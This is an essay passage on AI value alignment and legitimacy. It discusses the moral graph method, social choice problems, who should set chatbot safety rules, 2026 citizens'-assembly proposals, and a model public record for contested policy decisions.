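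### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a third route from answers to rules in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They start from cases, but ask people what they would pay attention to in making a good choice, instead of which reply they prefer. Their method has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It looks for the value behind the participant's first answer and summarises it on a card that lists what to pay attention to.
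2. Participants compare pairs of cards for a given situation. They judge whether a person who used to follow one value and now follows the other has become wiser.
3. Each judgment becomes an arrow from one value to the other. The arrows form the "moral graph", and the values that people broadly regard as wiser are the ones that should guide the model in that situation.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although these people had no extra votes.

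This is encouraging because participants can recognise that someone else understands a situation better, which they cannot express by voting on statements. However, the figures measure satisfaction with the process. The study did not train a model, so nobody could see whether participants would also have been satisfied with the chatbot's replies. A language model also conducted the interviews and wrote the summaries, and it may have made people's values sound gentler and more compatible than they were.

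For the evasive reply, one card might have the chatbot notice whether an angry user is ready to listen, and another might have it notice who else will be hurt if the remark goes unanswered. People in both groups might find the first card wiser in a private chat with someone in distress and the second wiser in a shared chat. The developer could then write a separate rule for each setting. But group A may judge the first card wiser in every setting, while group B judges the second wiser. The arrows would then point both ways, and the developer would again have no rule that both groups accept.

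## Deciding who has the final say

When groups A and B still want opposite rules, somebody has to choose, and the losing side can fairly ask why it should accept the choice. Suppose the developer lets the chatbot change the subject after a hateful remark, which 22 of the 30 people in group B objected to after the corrections. The developer could tell those 22 people that the rule is morally right, that it follows from something they already believe, or that they lost in a fair procedure.

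### What to tell the people who lost

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different values can consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even someone who found such a theory couldn't convince everybody by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different values. Building in one doctrine would impose it on those who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

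A policy could draw on what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A believer may oppose torture because life is sacred, and an atheist because torture causes suffering. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus worldwide, but warns that people may agree only on the wording. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and transparency. The meaning of those principles varied between documents, and companies had written the largest share of the documents.

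Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would belong to group A or group B could not favour her own side. If she gave priority to whoever stood to lose most, she would choose the strict rule, provided that silence hurts the targets of hatred more than a short objection bothers anyone else. But she would have to estimate both harms, which people also disagree about.

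Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI alignment is about treating people's claims fairly, and that the right principles are those that fair processes produce. They object to the common formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. The evasive reply, for example, may be helpful and harmless to the user who made the remark, but the formula doesn't settle what the chatbot owes to members of group B who aren't in the conversation.

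*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If so, the 22 objectors in group B might have a better case than a larger number of people who would only find an objection tiresome. The developer would then need a fair way to judge how strong each claim is, and the two groups disagree about that too.

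### Fair procedures and good results

Political philosophers disagree about why people who lose a fair vote should accept the result. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that democratic decisions have authority because they publicly treat people as equals. When people disagree about justice, giving each an equal say shows that nobody's judgment counts for less. On his view, a person who defies the result puts her own judgment above everyone else's.

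It is harder to justify giving this authority to a developer's panel. The 100 annotators had equal votes, but millions of other people had no vote. The developer also chose the question and could ignore the answer. Selecting the panel by lot would at least give everyone in the chosen population an equal chance of having a say.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that fairness alone does not justify a decision procedure. A coin toss treats both sides equally, but few people would let one settle a serious question of justice. In his view, a procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, and people with a wide range of reasonable views must be able to accept that it does. The need for this acceptance also counts against rule by experts, because even someone who knows best may have no right to command if others can reasonably deny that she knows best.

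Estlund's test is hard to apply to the evasive reply, since there are no known correct answers to check the panel's judgments against. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone who claims crowds reach better results needs a standard of "better" other than what the crowd thinks, or the claim is circular. A developer can still show that one procedure is better informed than another, for instance because it identified the ten people who had judged the wrong message.

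In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that on questions where reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither enough reason to think the output is correct nor enough political legitimacy to impose it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) finds problems with both purely democratic rule and rule by experts, and suggests combining expert judgment with public participation.

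There is a little evidence on whether people accept procedures that go against them. In a 2022 project, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States on seven ways to settle moral disputes, including democracy, debate and leaving the matter to experts. Participants still tended to accept six of the seven when told to imagine that the result contradicted their own view on abortion. But the question was set in a future society of brilliant, well-meaning people, and most participants expected the procedures to move towards their own opinions. The study doesn't show how people would react to losing a real vote run by a company.

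Popular agreement also doesn't make a rule right. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so developers shouldn't tie AI too closely to present morality. A fair procedure can therefore give objectors a reason to tolerate a rule while they argue against it, but not a reason to stop arguing. Objectors have much less reason to tolerate the rule if the developer has no way to change it when they turn out to be right.

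### Moral choices that come before the vote

A developer might hope to avoid moral choices by letting the public make them. Baum calls this passing the buck, and argues that it can't work because society has no single view for a machine to discover. Its "view" depends on three choices, which the designer has to make before anyone votes:

- **Standing:** whose views count. This is the boundary problem again. Baum's example is that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.
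- **Measurement:** how to find out what people think. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to favour speed if a car learns from her driving, and to favour saving energy if it asks her.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the views, for example by majority vote or with vetoes for groups.

For the 100 annotators, the developer could weight the groups 70:30 or equally, use the original or the corrected labels, and apply a majority vote or a group veto. The evasive reply counts as safe under three of these eight combinations and unsafe under five. With the corrected labels, only the choice between a majority vote and a group veto affects the result. The annotators can't settle that choice by voting, because they would need a rule for that vote too.

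Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's preferences still involves moral reasoning but moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. Seth Baum warns in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people could exploit the choice of population and aggregation rule to bias the result. For example, a developer who saw the labels first could pick whichever combination gave the verdict it wanted.

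Consultation is still useful, because a developer that must choose a population and a voting rule has less freedom than one that writes every rule itself, particularly if it publishes both choices before collecting any labels. The developer can also report whether another reasonable choice of population or voting rule would have changed the verdict on a reply. For most replies it wouldn't, so the dispute about procedure has no practical effect on them.

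### What annotators should not decide

Some decisions don't belong to a group even when everyone in it agrees. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using an example about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In an updated version, a chatbot can give an explicit novel to Anna, Ben or neither of them. Anna disapproves of the book, but would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would like to read it, but would prefer that Anna had to.

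| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Neither reads it | Only Anna reads it | Only Ben reads it |
| Ben | Only Anna reads it | Only Ben reads it | Neither reads it |

Anna would rather nobody read it than read it herself, so if adults may decide what they read, "neither" beats "only Anna". Ben would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "only Ben" beats "neither". But both prefer "only Anna" to "only Ben", so each option loses to another. Sen proved that any rule will produce such a deadlock for some set of preferences if it gives at least two people a private choice of this kind and follows every unanimous preference.

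Most people would let Ben read the book and leave Anna alone. This overrides a preference they share, on the grounds that it concerns what somebody else reads. A developer faces the same issue when annotators mark an explicit story "unsafe", since some may mean that they wouldn't want to read it and others that nobody should. The developer can ask annotators about each separately, and count an objection to another adult's reading only if it identifies a harm to someone else. This won't settle every case, since people can disagree about whether others are at risk, as they do over the evasive reply.

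A panel also shouldn't be able to vote away basic rights. If 80% of annotators accepted replies that demeaned a small religious group, their majority wouldn't justify those replies. Christiano's own argument implies this limit, because a vote that denies some people equal standing destroys the reason for respecting votes. Legal duties also limit what a panel can decide. For example, annotators can't authorise a company to produce child sexual abuse material.

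Lay annotators may not recognise severe dangers. Whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon depends on technical details. If most annotators judge such answers wrongly, the jury theorem implies that a larger panel will do even worse. Showing the details to 100 people also spreads the information that the policy is meant to restrict.

The public still has a part in these decisions. Experts can estimate how much an answer raises the risk of an attack, but they have no special authority over how much risk is worth accepting so that students can learn chemistry. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, proposes a similar division of work. Citizens would set values and acceptable levels of risk, and later review whether institutions kept to them, while specialists would diagnose technical incidents. For emergencies, citizens could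 set limits in advance on what officials may do.

Questions taken away from annotators still require human judgment, however. A right to privacy can conflict with a right to free expression, and somebody has to decide which prevails when a user asks about a politician's illness. Gabriel points out that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot. Laws also differ between countries, and some forbid criticism of the ruler. Experts can also disagree, or present a cautious policy as a technical finding.

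These are good reasons not to let an appeal to "rights" or "expertise" settle an argument, but they don't justify putting everything to a vote. Courts interpret rights without asking the majority each time, but judges publish their reasons and the losing side can often appeal. A developer that doesn't let annotators override a rule should likewise say who interprets the rule and how others can challenge the interpretation.

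### Who decides today

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company decides. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company published this version in January, with contributions from its own staff and outside reviewers. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, the document ranks Anthropic highest among those who may instruct Claude, above users and the businesses that build on the model.

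OpenAI's staff approve the Model Spec, which gives users and outside developers a limited say in how models behave. OpenAI assigns each rule and instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can change defaults, such as tone, but can't override "hard rules", which mostly forbid behaviour that could break the law or contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a sensible reason to keep the list of hard rules short, but OpenAI still decides what goes on it.

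Companies also settle new moral questions on their users' behalf. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that Anthropic's rewritten usage policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, will forbid prolonged and pointless cruelty towards the company's models. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. The rule covers only extreme cases and may be a reasonable precaution, but users who think nobody can wrong a chatbot will also have to follow it.

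Both companies publish their rules, so outsiders can criticise them. OpenAI adds that publication limits the company, because it has to make any change openly. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), an earlier version of the California essay, replies that transparency is not democratic authorisation. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution", because a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and Anthropic's document wasn't written to do that. Publishing a rule helps the 22 objectors see what they are objecting to, but it gives them no power to change it.

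### Candidates for authority

| Who decides | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system and can correct it quickly | Profits from some rules, and nobody elected it |
| Experts | Can recognise technical dangers | Have no special authority over values |
| Legislature | Voters can remove it, and its laws bind every developer | Acts slowly, and its authority stops at the border |
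| Users | Live with the chatbot's replies | Can't speak for other people it affects |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Have time to learn and no election to win | Voters can't remove them, and organisers can steer them |

A legislature has the clearest claim to bind people who disagree. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first approach" to alignment, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) traces the law's special authority to the fact that the political community writes it. But legislators can't rule on each kind of chatbot reply. The evasive reply is lawful in most places, so obeying the law wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should give it. A legislature that regulated such replies in detail would give the government considerable power over what people can read.

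Countries could also build their own models. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a publicly mandated national model can have a democratic legitimacy that commercial models lack. Global companies design their models to work everywhere, which in practice makes them "fully accountable nowhere". A national model would be accountable to one country's public. But the government might use it to favour itself, and people who preferred a foreign chatbot would still be subject to its developer's rules.

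No candidate is good at everything, which is a reason to divide the decisions among them. A legislature could set the minimum that every developer must meet, and experts could estimate dangers. Citizens chosen by lot could weigh competing values, users could control what affects only themselves, and the developer could apply the results. Somebody would still have to decide which body handles a disputed question. The developer shouldn't have the final say on that, because it could keep any inconvenient question for itself by calling it technical.

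### Two proposals from 2026

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" for the United States. One hundred randomly selected citizens would receive three months of briefings and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each document behave, but would not choose between the documents.

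No company would have to adopt any of the three. But the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them, and Frazier expects few companies to give up that business. The council would have real power without a law dictating how every chatbot behaves.

The design has weaknesses. The council could only choose among the submitted documents, so if every submission allowed a plain change of subject, its members couldn't demand anything stricter. Companies could write most of the submissions and then adopt whichever of the three winners suited them best. Small minorities could also be left out, since a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member on a purely random council of 100 about 37% of the time. It would help to let the council amend single rules from the start and hear from groups with no member on it.

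In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a worldwide process with three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would draft a text from the answers. People would then discuss the draft online in groups with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the text.

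Landemore accepts that the early drafts would have limited legitimacy. The participants might not represent humanity, and AI models can flatten the differences between cultures when they summarise opinions. She answers that many respected constitutions came from processes that excluded women, and that later generations corrected them. The comparison shows that an unfair start can be corrected, but also that the correction can be slow, since the exclusion lasted a long time in many countries.

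In September 2026, Landemore and Tang called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). Their subject is how fast companies should develop AI, but one of their arguments also applies to safety policies. They say that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the companies engage them and they use the companies' own definitions of risk. For the same reason, an objector in group B has little cause to trust a review of the policy by people the developer picked and instructed.

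### Consultation without power

Landemore also says the companies failed to follow through on earlier consultations. She advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input in 2023, but a small internal team wrote the constitution it published in 2026. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that constitutions look ceremonial unless somebody adopts them in public, publishes the reasons and can amend them through public procedures.

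The charge is partly fair. Public input led both companies to change their rules, but they chose the questions and remained free to ignore the answers. A consultation on those terms can improve a policy by giving the developer new information, but it gives the losing side little reason to accept the result, because the developer could just as easily have overruled the winners.

Landemore's global text wouldn't be legally binding either. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. That kind of influence depends on many organisations taking the text seriously, and would come too late for a rule that a developer has to write this month.

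A developer that isn't ready to hand over the decision could still promise, before a consultation begins, to adopt the result unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing. An outside body could judge whether that reason is good enough. The promise should also state which subjects are excluded, such as legal duties and weapons. Participants would then know how much power they have before they agree to take part.

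### What a decision should record

Outsiders can judge a decision only if they know how the developer made it. For the evasive reply, a short public record might contain the following invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May the chatbot change the subject after a hateful remark? |
| Population | Users of the chatbot: 70 people from group A and 30 from group B. No non-users took part. |
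| Rule | Majority vote, chosen before labelling began |
| Result | 65 accept the reply and 35 object |
| Dissent by group | 13 of 70 in group A (19%) and 22 of 30 in group B (73%). Most say that silence looks like agreement. |
| Overruled | Most of group B wanted a ban. The policy team refused because users dislike lectures. |
| Appeal | Anyone may submit new evidence or a better rule. An outside panel replies in public within 60 days and can order a new vote. |

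Someone other than the original decision-makers needs to hear the appeal. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent. Its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. A safety policy needs an appeal against the rule itself, because one sentence in the policy may affect millions of conversations.

Keeping such a record takes little effort, and it makes a weak decision easier to attack. A member of group B reading this one could point out that the people most often targeted by hatred made up less than a third of the panel, and that a group veto would have reversed the verdict. She could also answer the reason for overruling her group by arguing that disagreeing in one sentence before changing the subject is hardly a lecture, and that nothing in the record shows anyone considered this compromise. The outside panel could then order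 a vote on that compromise.
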